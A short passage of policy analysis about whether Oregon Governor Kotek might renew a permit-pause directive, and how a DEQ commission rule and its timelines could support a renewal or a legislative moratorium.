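Kotek might instead renew her directive, especially if lawmakers were close to agreement. A renewal would be harder to defend than the original, because she justified the first pause as giving the Legislature a limited time to act, and by July that time would have passed. If lawmakers had rejected a moratorium, opponents could argue that she was imposing what the Legislature had refused to pass, the same complaint that fuel companies made about Governor Brown's climate order.

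A renewal would be easier to defend if the commission adopted it as a rule. For an ordinary rule to take effect on 1 July, DEQ would have to notify legislators by 13 May, while they were still debating their own bills. A temporary rule could run from 1 July to 28 December. If lawmakers had passed a moratorium without an emergency clause, the temporary rule would cover the gap until the law took effect on 26 September. The commission would then have a much better reason for urgency than it had in October 2026, because a rush for permits could defeat a law the Legislature had already passed.
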